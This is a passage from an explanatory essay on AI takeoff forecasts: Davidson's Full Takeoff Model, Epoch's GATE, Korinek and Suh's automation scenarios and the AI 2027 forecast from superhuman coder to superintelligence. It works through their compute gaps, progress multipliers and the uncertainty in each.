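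By default, f₀ is 10 percent and T is 10^36.5 operations. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is about 10.8 OOMs below T. Epoch set S by assuming that automation would begin to rise 45 percent of the way along this distance. The gap is the remaining 55 percent, or about 5.9 OOMs. Epoch's suggested range for the gap is 40 to 80 percent of the distance, or about 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs.

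These figures start from 10 percent of tasks. With the formula above, each OOM adds about 15 points, so going from 20 to 100 percent takes about 5.3 OOMs, somewhat more than Davidson's 4. (Elsewhere in *GATE*, Epoch defines the gap as starting at 20 percent, which would make this figure the full 5.9 OOMs.) The comparison is also loose because Epoch's initial 10 percent includes work that computers and other machines had already taken over, and its tasks are not limited to cognitive ones. Epoch measures effective compute against the algorithms of 2025 and Davidson against those of 2020, so comparing the sizes of the gaps is safer than comparing the requirements themselves.

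Epoch's figure is not independent support for Davidson's, because Epoch adopted the idea of the gap from him and took its requirement for full automation from Cotra, whose work he also used. Epoch chose 55 percent by assuming that substantial automation would begin within about a decade, during which training would grow by 5 OOMs on current trends. It describes the evidence for this setting as weak. It based the low end of the range on the views of AI researchers who expect rapid gains, and assumed that 2 OOMs might be enough to take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy.

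*GATE* includes the trade-off between training and running compute that David Schneider-Joseph wanted in Davidson's simulation. By default, 2 extra OOMs of running compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute, up to a limit of 5 extra OOMs of running compute. At that limit, AI can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 300 times larger. If developers could use this option fully at both milestones, both training runs would shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them would stay the same.

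Epoch chose the straight-line rule because it is simple, and users could replace it with any other curve. Under this rule, each additional percentage point of tasks takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, so going from 99 to 100 percent takes only about 16 percent more. That is implausible because the last 1 percent could include the most difficult work people do.

### Whether there is an end point

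In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the case where the hardest tasks are harder than this. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much compute a machine needs to do the task. At any time, machines can do every task below some level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially. The share of work machines can do depends on how many tasks lie below that level.

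Complexity here is the compute needed to *do* a task, while Davidson's gap concerns the compute needed to *train* AI that can do it. Some tasks may take little compute to do but be very hard to learn. But in both models, a level rises over a range of tasks, so the shape of that range matters in the same way.

If there is a most complex task, the rising level reaches it in a finite time and automation is complete. In their main scenarios for AGI, Korinek and Suh assume a distribution in which each OOM brings the same share of tasks within reach, as in Epoch's rule. If there is no most complex task, full automation never comes. They model this with a Pareto distribution, which has an endless tail of ever harder tasks:

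share of tasks still out of reach = (complexity that machines can handle)^(−λ)

Under this formula, each OOM removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks, and the constant λ sets that fraction. Suppose each OOM halves the remaining tasks and AI can already do 20 percent of all tasks. After 4 more OOMs it can do 95 percent. It needs about 6.3 OOMs to reach 99 percent and 9.6 to reach 99.9 percent. It never reaches 100 percent, so the gap between 20 and 100 percent is infinite. If a forecaster settles for "approximately all" tasks, the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how many exceptions the forecaster allows.

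There is good reason to think that an end point exists. Human brains have finite computing power, so the computing that any human task requires is presumably limited too. The same argument extends to learning. Epoch cites Cotra's estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. A finite amount of computing is therefore enough to learn human skills with the brain's own methods, but the methods of 2020 might not be able to do it with any amount. Even if they could, Davidson's figure for AGI is 12 OOMs higher than Cotra's estimate, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about where the limit is.

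New kinds of work need not push the limit further away. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly combine the same small tasks in new ways. For example, writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down and checking the answer, which are old skills. If they are right, the set of basic tasks can stay fixed while the list of occupations changes.

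A long tail of difficult tasks can make the gap much larger even if AI can eventually do all of them. In another of their scenarios, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves such a tail. People keep some of these tasks for themselves for legal or cultural reasons. Those tasks would not delay Davidson's milestone, which depends on what AI could do, but technically hard tasks would. Suppose that AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks at 10^32 operations, 98 percent at 10^36, and all of them at 10^39. The gap from 20 to 98 percent is 4 OOMs, as in Davidson's central case, but the gap from 20 to 100 percent is 7.

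## From compute gap to calendar years

How many years a gap of 4 OOMs represents depends on how fast the largest training runs grow. The *Takeoff speeds report* treats the gap as a distance and divides it by a speed:

years to cross the gap = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs of effective compute gained per year

Because effective compute is the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

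growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of operations per dollar + growth of spending

This is exact only for continuous growth rates, which compound at every moment instead of once a year. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g for t years becomes e^(g × t) times as large, where e is about 2.718. At a continuous rate of 30 percent, it grows about 35 percent in a year.

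In the made-up example with a gap of 6 OOMs, spending grows at 30 percent a year, operations per dollar at 40 percent and software efficiency at 40 percent. The total is 110 percent, so effective compute triples every year. Crossing the gap takes about 12.6 years, because e^(1.1 × 12.6) is about a million.

### Growth from human effort alone

Davidson first asks how long the crossing would take if people used each new AI only for demonstrations, so that it never helped with research or added to the economy. He still expects investment to grow much faster after wake-up, when the world recognises AI's economic potential. When he was writing, companies invested tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions to world output.

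| What grows | Pace after wake-up | Continuous rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years | 22% |
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run | Rises quickly, then stops at a cap | 72% |
| Operations per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first | 23% |
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 31% |

(Davidson describes the second row as a tripling each year, but a continuous rate of 72 percent is only a doubling, and his totals fit the doubling.)

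He based the first row on the growth of chip makers' revenue, chip factory construction times and the wartime expansion of munitions production. The last two rows come from growth models fitted to past research spending. In these models, operations per dollar double about five times each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles. Efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on software research.

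Hardware improves slowly at first, even though each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles hardware performance five times. After wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows at 17 percent, up from about 5 percent. Cumulative spending responds much more slowly because it already includes decades of earlier spending. Its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10 percent.

Davidson chose a cautious rate of software progress. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he assumed that the algorithms relevant to AGI had been doubling only every 2.5 years. A faster rate would speed up takeoff and bring AGI forward by two to five years.

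Together, the four sources add about 0.7 OOMs a year. This falls to about 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. If raising this share covers 1 of the 4 OOMs, the other 3 take 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8. If the gap were only 2 OOMs, the same reasoning would give two to three years. Halving the gap cuts the time by about two thirds because devoting more of the existing chips to one training run covers a larger part of a narrow gap.

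### One step of the Full Takeoff Model

The toy estimate leaves out any help from AI. The Full Takeoff Model includes it by moving forward in small steps of time and recalculating the growth rates at each one. In Davidson's central case, a step near the start of takeoff works like this:

1. The model multiplies software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending, and finds that the largest training run has reached 10^32 operations in effective compute. AI can therefore perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy.
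2. It checks whether there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people doing those tasks. There usually are.
3. It calculates how much the world produces and how much hardware and software research gets done, now that AI does some of the work and people can concentrate on the rest.
4. The research raises software efficiency and operations per dollar. Higher output leaves more money for training runs. The next step starts from these larger numbers, so AI can do slightly more than 20 percent of tasks.

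For the third of these calculations, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function is a formula for calculating output from inputs, which here are human labour, equipment and the computing power that runs AI workers. Human investment and automation both increase the amount of research, and their effects multiply. If people double their research effort while AI doubles what that effort achieves, four times as much research gets done.

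Wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks, so investment has already sped up by the time takeoff begins. Automation may also be further along in research than in the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks, it might be able to do 40 percent of those in research.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a later model of AI research that uses almost the same framework. It compares the feedback from effective compute to the feedback from capital in standard growth economics. An AI's research can produce more effective compute, which then trains a better AI, much as a factory's output can pay for more factories.

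### How much unautomated tasks hold progress back

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers. If AI keeps pace at the tasks it has taken over, output doubles. In general, if AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (1 − x)

AI can usually do better than keep pace, because developers can run far more copies than there were workers. But a flood of AI output on half the tasks is only worth so much while people still do the other half at human speed. A thousand drafts of a contract don't help much if one person has to negotiate it. With unlimited AI labour, output rises by a factor of

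1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The constant ρ (rho), which is negative here, describes how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If tasks substitute less well, ρ is further below zero and the exponent is smaller, such as 1.5 when ρ is −2. He based his guess on evidence he calls only weakly relevant.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
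|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The same formula applies to research, where "output" means the amount of research done in a year. Multiplying that amount doesn't permanently speed up progress by the same factor, because useful ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Equipment also limits research, though less tightly than it limits world output. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour with today's equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computing power available for experiments is the limit.

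A rough calculation shows how this shortens takeoff. Suppose people alone would need 12 years to cross 4 OOMs, or 3 years for each. Suppose also that each OOM adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, and that progress speeds up only by the smallest increase in the table. During the first OOM, AI goes from 20 to 40 percent of tasks and people do an average of 70 percent, so the crossing takes 70 percent as long as it otherwise would:

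- From 20 to 40 percent: 2.1 years
- From 40 to 60 percent: 1.5 years
- From 60 to 80 percent: 0.9 years
- From 80 to 100 percent: 0.3 years

The total is 4.8 years, or 40 percent of the original 12. Davidson's simulations also show automation shortening the interval by a factor of about 2.5. The close match is partly luck, because the full model allows larger gains from AI but also makes ideas harder to find. In both, most of the interval passes while AI can do less than 60 percent of tasks. By the time AI can do 80 percent, almost all of the time available to prepare for AGI has passed.

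### From 8 years to 3

Davidson's estimate changed several times as he added parts to the calculation.

| Version | Interval |
|---|---|
| Toy model, without help from AI | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, without help from AI | 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model with automation | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 4 years |
| Median when AI research can also be easier to automate | 3 years |

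The increase from 8 to 12 years comes from bottlenecks in human investment that the toy model left out. For example, the full model includes a delay between hardware research and the resulting chips, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. Automation then shortens the interval to 5 years.

To find out how uncertain this was, Davidson and Epoch AI did a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. For most inputs, Davidson had chosen a conservative value that slows takeoff, a best guess, and an aggressive value that speeds it up. Each run was equally likely to draw a value from either side of the best guess. On each side, the draw was log-uniform, so equal *proportional* changes were equally likely. For example, if one side ran from 1 to 100, a value from 1 to 10 was as likely as one from 10 to 100.

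The draws were correlated. In runs where spending on software research grew quickly, spending on hardware usually did too. Runs in which AGI was hard to train tended to have wider gaps and slower growth in investment. If the inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, the model redrew all the inputs except the training requirement for AGI. This removed many wide gaps, which explains the fall from 5 years to 4.

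The table below shows the results for the general economy, along with those from a second set of runs that assumed AGI was much easier to train, with a median requirement of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. The last column gives Davidson's own view after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Main runs | Runs with easier AGI | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
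| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

The often-quoted figure of three years is the middle of a very wide range. One run in ten gave less than ten months, and one in ten gave more than 12 years. This range excludes the runs that did not reach full automation by 2100, which were more than a tenth of the total. Takeoff tends to be slower when AGI is hard to train, so including those runs would probably raise the figures at the slow end.

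The model's website gives a median interval of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, while Davidson's summary gives 2.9 years and 2043. The difference is small compared with the spread.

In most runs with an interval under a year, the compute gap is narrow and the developer has enough spare chips to cross it by moving them into a single training run. In other runs this short, AI has already automated much of AI research by the time takeoff starts.

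Davidson also varied each input separately to see which mattered most. The training requirement for AGI and the size of the gap had the largest effects. The third was how much progress suffers when many researchers work at once, and the fourth was how much software improves with research. The fifth was how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and the sixth was the strength of the bottleneck from unautomated tasks. The seventh was how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer.

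He gives an interval of less than a year about 10 percentage points more probability than the simulations do, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump instead of smoothly. He puts the chance of a substantial jump around human level at about 6 percent. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30 percent longer than in the simulations, because organisations need time to deploy AI, find new work for people and gather training data. These adjustments nearly cancel out at the median but widen the range at both ends.

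### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

If the effective compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because AI reaches the 20 percent milestone with less effective compute and so starts speeding up research earlier.

Suppose training AGI takes 10^36 operations, the largest training run so far has used 10^28, and human effort alone adds half an order of magnitude a year. Suppose also that AI doesn't help until it can do 20 percent of tasks, and then cuts the remaining time to 40 percent, as in the rough calculation above.

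| Gap | Time until AI can do 20 percent | Interval from 20 to 100 percent | Time until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 12 years | 1.6 years | 13.6 years |
| 6 OOMs | 4 years | 4.8 years | 8.8 years |

The wider gap triples the interval but brings AGI almost five years closer. People have less time to prepare overall, but more years in which AI is powerful enough for them to see what is coming.

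In Davidson's central case, help from AI brings AGI forward by about six years compared with a forecast that ignores that help. He therefore thinks AGI will probably arrive before 2060 unless it is very hard to train *and* the gap is narrow. If AGI were very hard to train but the gap were wider, weaker AI would still arrive early enough to help people reach it.

This trade-off appears only when the training requirement for AGI stays fixed. The Monte Carlo runs also vary that requirement, and runs with a later AGI date tend to have a longer interval. This is because a higher requirement delays AGI and also leaves room for a wider gap. It also means that developers will probably have used up their spare chips before takeoff starts.

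### What could make the interval longer

The formula for effective compute has no term for data. Davidson acknowledges that takeoff could be slower if good data and training environments take a long time to produce, or faster if their supply can grow quickly. Unlike the other inputs, high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years. AI might produce useful training data itself, but models trained on too much AI-written text could learn its mistakes.

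*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which automation depends on data and production generates more of it. At first, AI uses data that already exists, and the share of tasks it can do rises steadily. The rise slows once AI has automated about 95 percent of tasks. After that, the share left to people shrinks as a power law, so each further halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if people still did 4 percent of tasks after 20 years and the share fell in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, they would do 2 percent after 40 years and 1 percent after 80.

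This is almost the reverse of the Full Takeoff Model, in which progress is fastest just before full automation. The two models could give the same date for when AI will be able to do 90 percent of tasks and still differ by decades on the last few percent. Which one is more accurate probably depends on whether AI can learn rare tasks from little data, as people do.

Crowding in research could also slow takeoff. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress, because some of them repeat each other's work. Rival companies and countries keep their results secret, and a boom attracts money to bad projects. Economists often represent this by raising research effort to a power below 1. With a power of 0.7, ten times the effort produces about five times the progress, but with a power of 0.1, only about 1.3 times. If the true figure is near the low end, adding millions of AI researchers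 would speed up progress much less than in proportion to their number.

But estimates based on human researchers may exaggerate the crowding problem for AI. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and employers hire less able people, so extra spending buys less research. Copies of an AI are all equally able. Developers could also run fewer copies at higher speed, which would reduce duplicated work. If crowding is severe, these differences would give AI a very large advantage over human researchers.

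The rule that automating half of tasks at least doubles output is also open to doubt. A company may replace a worker with an AI that does a worse job because the AI costs much less. Total output could then rise by much less than the rule implies. Davidson's definition of automation excludes such cases, but it doesn't guarantee that displaced workers will find equally valuable work. His model assumes that they move to other tasks immediately. Epoch AI's *GATE* lets users compare two extremes, one in which displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks and one in which they leave the workforce for good.

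Weaker economic growth would probably affect the interval less than it affects living standards. In the Full Takeoff Model, raising world growth from 3 to 7 percent a year adds only 4 percentage points to the growth of spending on training runs, while the share of the world's chips used in the largest run can grow at 72 percent a year. The share of income people are willing to invest in AI matters more, and Davidson describes his assumptions about this as "hacky". He set growth rates for before and after wake-up without modelling why anyone would choose to invest. *GATE* replaces these with a planner who invests to maximise people's consumption over time and pays extra for building too fast. This explains why investment happens, although a single benevolent planner is a poor model of competing AI companies.

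Delays in using AI could lengthen or shorten the interval. If companies take years to put early systems to work, those systems speed up research later and takeoff lasts longer. If only weak AI faces long delays, most of the speed-up arrives at once. Davidson expects fairly short delays in chip production and AI research, because neither depends on winning over wary customers.

A sudden shortage of chips would also slow progress. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could stop the growth of training runs for a year or more. This would lengthen the interval only if it happened after AI had reached the 20 percent milestone. If it happened earlier, both milestones would come later, and the time between them might hardly change.

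AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and checkers, which is another reason to expect a slow takeoff. Davidson includes this in his strongest case for a long interval, but he suggests that progress might be faster in paid work. Investment in game-playing AI grew more slowly, and the programs did nothing to speed up research on their successors. Beginners also don't get paid to play chess, so the range that matters for the economy may be narrower than the full range of human skill. He calls this a very important subject for further research, and the slow progress in games is probably the best evidence against intervals of only a few years.

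### The forecast since 2023

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 with its original settings, but computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. Updating the inputs moves the median date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, with its own median settings, gives 2034.

These are dates for AGI, and the AI Futures Project doesn't give a new interval from 20 to 100 percent, but the faster growth in inputs might shorten it. The largest training run grew from about 3 × 10^24 operations in mid-2022 to about 5 × 10^25 at the start of 2025, or roughly half an OOM a year. Davidson's toy model had *effective* compute, which also counts better algorithms, growing at that rate on average. If software efficiency also doubled every year, effective compute would grow by about 0.8 OOMs a year, and people alone would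 cross a gap of 4 OOMs in about 5 years instead of 8.

But fast growth before takeoff doesn't guarantee fast growth during it. Some of the recent increase came from spending more on each training run, which can't continue at the same pace forever. If developers reach their spending limits just as AI reaches the 20 percent milestone, they will have to cross the gap mostly through better hardware and algorithms. AGI would still arrive earlier than Davidson forecast, but takeoff could last as long as he forecast, or longer.

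In Davidson's second set of runs, the median date for full automation is late 2033, close to the date from *GATE*, and the median interval is 1.7 years. The date is early in these runs because they assume AGI is easier to train, whereas the later updates also rely on faster growth in compute and algorithms. An interval of about two years would be consistent with an early AGI date, but the date alone doesn't establish it.

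## From superhuman coder to superintelligence in AI 2027

Davidson built his growth model to follow AI up to the point where it can do all research, not to forecast what happens afterwards. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast the last part of that progress and what follows. Their forecast accompanies the AI 2027 scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence by December. They estimate that going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year, with a very wide range.

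AI 2027 bases its milestones on AI research because it predicts that AI progress will speed up mainly through AI improving its own software. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while chips with a better design take a long time to reach data centres in large numbers. The report therefore examines how fast AI would improve through better software alone, with no growth in computing power.

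### The four milestones

A company has a superhuman coder (SC) when 5 percent of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need to be able to run 30,000 agents. The agents have to cover the specialities of all the company's top coders. They write the code for experiments, but they don't have to think of the experiments or decide which to run first. The number of human researchers is the number the company would have employed without automation, so a company can't reach the milestone by firing people.

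A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard of speed and number of copies, but for the *whole* job of the best human AI researcher. It mainly adds research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Coding is part of research, so an SAR can't arrive before an SC. The two could arrive together if coding is the last skill AI needs to do the whole job.

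Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) relative to human skill, because it is hard to describe what an AI far better than any human researcher would do. A SIAR exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at an AI company. The gap is a ratio, so if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, two gaps make the SIAR 4 × 4 = 16 times as good as the best researcher. It must also meet the SAR's standard for speed and number of copies.

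Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this to every cognitive task. In every field, including law and medicine, the AI has to exceed the best human professional by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. This median covers the whole field, not just the staff of one leading company.

### Turning human years into calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate two quantities for each pair of neighbouring milestones. The human-only time is how long OpenBrain's researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next if they couldn't use the new AI in their research and had no more staff or chips than before. The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. A multiplier of 5 means the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI help.

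In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains the method with rough numbers. If humans would need three years to get from one milestone to the next, and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year. He thinks this division is fair because people and AI would start from the same point, with the same easy ideas already used up. But AI improves along the way, so the simulation smoothly raises the speed multiplier from its value at the first milestone to its value at the next.

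| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier at start | Multiplier at end | Simulated time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 | 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 | 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 | 0.16 years |

If the SC arrives in March 2027, the median dates are July 2027 for the SAR, November 2027 for the SIAR and April 2028 for ASI. The median date for ASI is thus about 13 months after the SC, somewhat more than the sum of the median lengths of the three steps, because the medians of such lopsided distributions don't simply add. The 80 percent range for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

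A short formula reproduces the simulated medians. Let H be the human-only time, and let m₁ and m₂ be the multipliers at the start and the end. Suppose the multiplier grows exponentially with progress, so that after a fraction x of the work it is m₁ × (m₂/m₁)^x. Each small piece of work takes as long as humans would need for it, divided by the multiplier at that moment. Adding up all the pieces gives

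time = (H ÷ m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

The first bracket is the time the gap would take if the multiplier stayed at m₁. The rest of the formula is the fraction of that time the gap takes when the multiplier rises instead.

- SC to SAR: 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 1.61 = 0.40 years
- SAR to SIAR: 0.76 × 0.9 ÷ 2.30 = 0.30 years
- SIAR to ASI: 0.38 × 0.875 ÷ 2.08 = 0.16 years

The second and third results match the simulation. The first is too high because the human-only time of 4 years leaves out a 15 percent chance that the first SC is already an SAR, in which case the gap is zero. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years, and the formula then gives 0.34.

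The formula also shows that an interval of about a year depends heavily on AI research speeding up well beyond 25 times, but hardly at all on whether the speedup ever reaches 2,000. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the last two gaps would take (19 + 95) ÷ 25 = 4.6 years instead of about half a year. If it rose to 250 and stopped there, the last gap would take less than three months longer than in the forecast.

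### Estimating the human-only times

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first gap by considering what the superhuman coder might lack. They give a 15 percent chance that it lacks nothing, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge.

AI 2027 gives a 25 percent chance that developers only need to build new training exercises, such as managing a team of coders or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. Its rough estimate is that this would take people about two years. It gives a 30 percent chance that such exercises would need much more computing power than the superhuman coder's training did, so developers would have to wait for more efficient algorithms. In the remaining 30 percent, the obstacle is scientific, and research might require AI that learns from far fewer examples or a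 new way to train AI on work that nobody can easily grade. The rough estimate for each of these last two cases is five years. Leaving out the 15 percent case, the median is 4 years, with an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10.

All this assumes a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most obstacles that would rule out a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 would also have ruled out an SC. That argument is about an early SC, but Lifland expected a later one. *Timelines Forecast* gives his overall median as 2030 (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). If he was right, the interval might be different.

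The 19 years for the second gap come from a calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research ever done on AI software multiplies the value of an AI's work by the same amount. They estimate that AI will match OpenBrain's median researcher after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that people alone would need another 5 years to reach the SAR. Going from the median researcher to the SAR therefore multiplies total research by 15/10, or 1.5. The SIAR is twice as far beyond the SAR, so total research has to grow by that factor two more times:

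15 × (15/10)² − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years

The 5-year figure is a guess, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 25, and the calculation magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 10 years, the calculation would give 20 × (20/10)² − 20 = 60 years, and the simulated time for this gap would be about 0.9 years instead of 0.3.

Economists who study this question often express the assumption as a number, r, which here is how many times the value of AI's work doubles each time total research doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the step from the median researcher to the SAR multiplies this value by about 5, which is 2.3 doublings. The step requires only 0.6 doublings of research, so r is about 4. They report that Davidson's best guess for r was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2. The table shows what these values of r would imply if everything else in the calculation stayed the same.

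| r | Human-only time, SAR to SIAR | Time with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 | 89 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 520 years | 8 years |

Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher value by arguing that he should focus more on what new algorithms can do that old ones couldn't match with any realistic amount of computing power. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they think he should raise it further. They may be right, but they concede that these gains are harder to measure. The choice between an interval of months and one of years therefore rests largely on intuition.

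Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the last gap in jumps, each as hard as going from SAR to SIAR. They guess that meeting the stricter, field-wide standard in AI research takes a bit less than one jump, and that becoming equally good at everything else takes about half a jump. After a small upward adjustment, they use 1.5 jumps. Total research is 33.75 years when SIAR arrives, and each jump multiplies it by 2.25. The central values give 33.75 × 2.25^1.5 − 33.75, or about 80 more years of research. Varying the inputs raises the median to 95 years and gives an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million. They think the top of that range is probably too high.

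### Estimating the multipliers

A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to speed up research only about fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, work out what the results mean and decide what to try next.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reach the figure by multiplying several guesses. The largest, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from concentrating chips on the most promising project. Today, giving the best team all of a company's chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one ended, so the team could go nearly five times as fast. They also include smaller factors for running smaller experiments, wasting fewer runs on bugs and testing more things at once. They reduce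 the estimate a little because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

The same method gives an SAR a multiplier of 417, with a 90 percent range of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and used 25 instead, based on two other methods.

One of them starts with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast but have no more chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. To estimate how much this would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60 percent of their current pace. In a Twitter poll of 185 people, the median respondent expected ten times as much computing power to make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that both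 groups needed less computing power than researchers at leading AI companies, so they lowered the 60 percent to 40.

They extrapolate from this that a thirtieth of the computing power would cut the pace to 22 percent, which leaves a speed-up of 30 × 0.22, or about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26 percent, which would make it nearly 8.) They then make three adjustments:

- Having 30 times as many researchers triples progress. This is a guess.
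- Making every researcher as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. Eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, gave a median of 6.25 for the difference between a company with only its best researchers and one with only median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the square root, because a real company's staff already fall somewhere in between.
- Shared blind spots cut progress roughly in half. They call this a wild guess.

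The result is 26, with a 90 percent range of 8 to 139.

The other method uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Five researchers from leading AI companies imagined replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a human. They estimated that AI would then progress about 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because they need the speed-up in software alone, and software accounts for about half of AI progress. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for researcher quality, and their simulation gives a speed-up of 24 times.

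Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. Without that factor, each method gives about 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were probably right to reject 417. The five interviewees also estimated the effects of separate improvements, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. Multiplied together, these estimates gave an average speed-up of 14, while the interviewees' direct estimates averaged only 5. People seem to arrive at larger totals when they break a speed-up into parts. That is also a reason to distrust the SC's multiplier of 5, which comes only from breaking the speed-up into parts. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this problem.

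AI 2027 bases its SIAR estimate on the same survey of eight people. When asked about research taste alone, they gave a median gap of 3.25x between a company's best and median researchers. The SIAR is two such gaps above the SAR, and 3.25² is about 10, so AI 2027 multiplies the SAR's progress multiplier of 25 by 10 to get 250. The same method gives a further factor of about 18 from SIAR to ASI, but AI 2027 reduces it to 8 because research should get harder, so the ASI's multiplier is 2,000.

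These are very large extrapolations from the speed-ups observed at the time. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay criticising the forecast, one of the forecasters cited a late-2024 survey of four AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI made research 1.15 times as fast.

### How much rests on judgement

That essay objects that each step in the forecast is a guess that depends on the one before, so confidence in the final answer should be much lower than confidence in any single step. It singles out the last gap, where the size of the jump to ASI depends on several guesses at once.

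Kokotajlo and Lifland largely accept this. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times are the biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. One commenter on the essay thought the step from excellence at AI research to excellence at everything badly needed more argument. In a reply that the critic reprinted in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland said that skill at long projects should transfer between fields and that an AI that learns efficiently could quickly pick up any missing knowledge. He admitted they hadn't got around to justifying the step properly.

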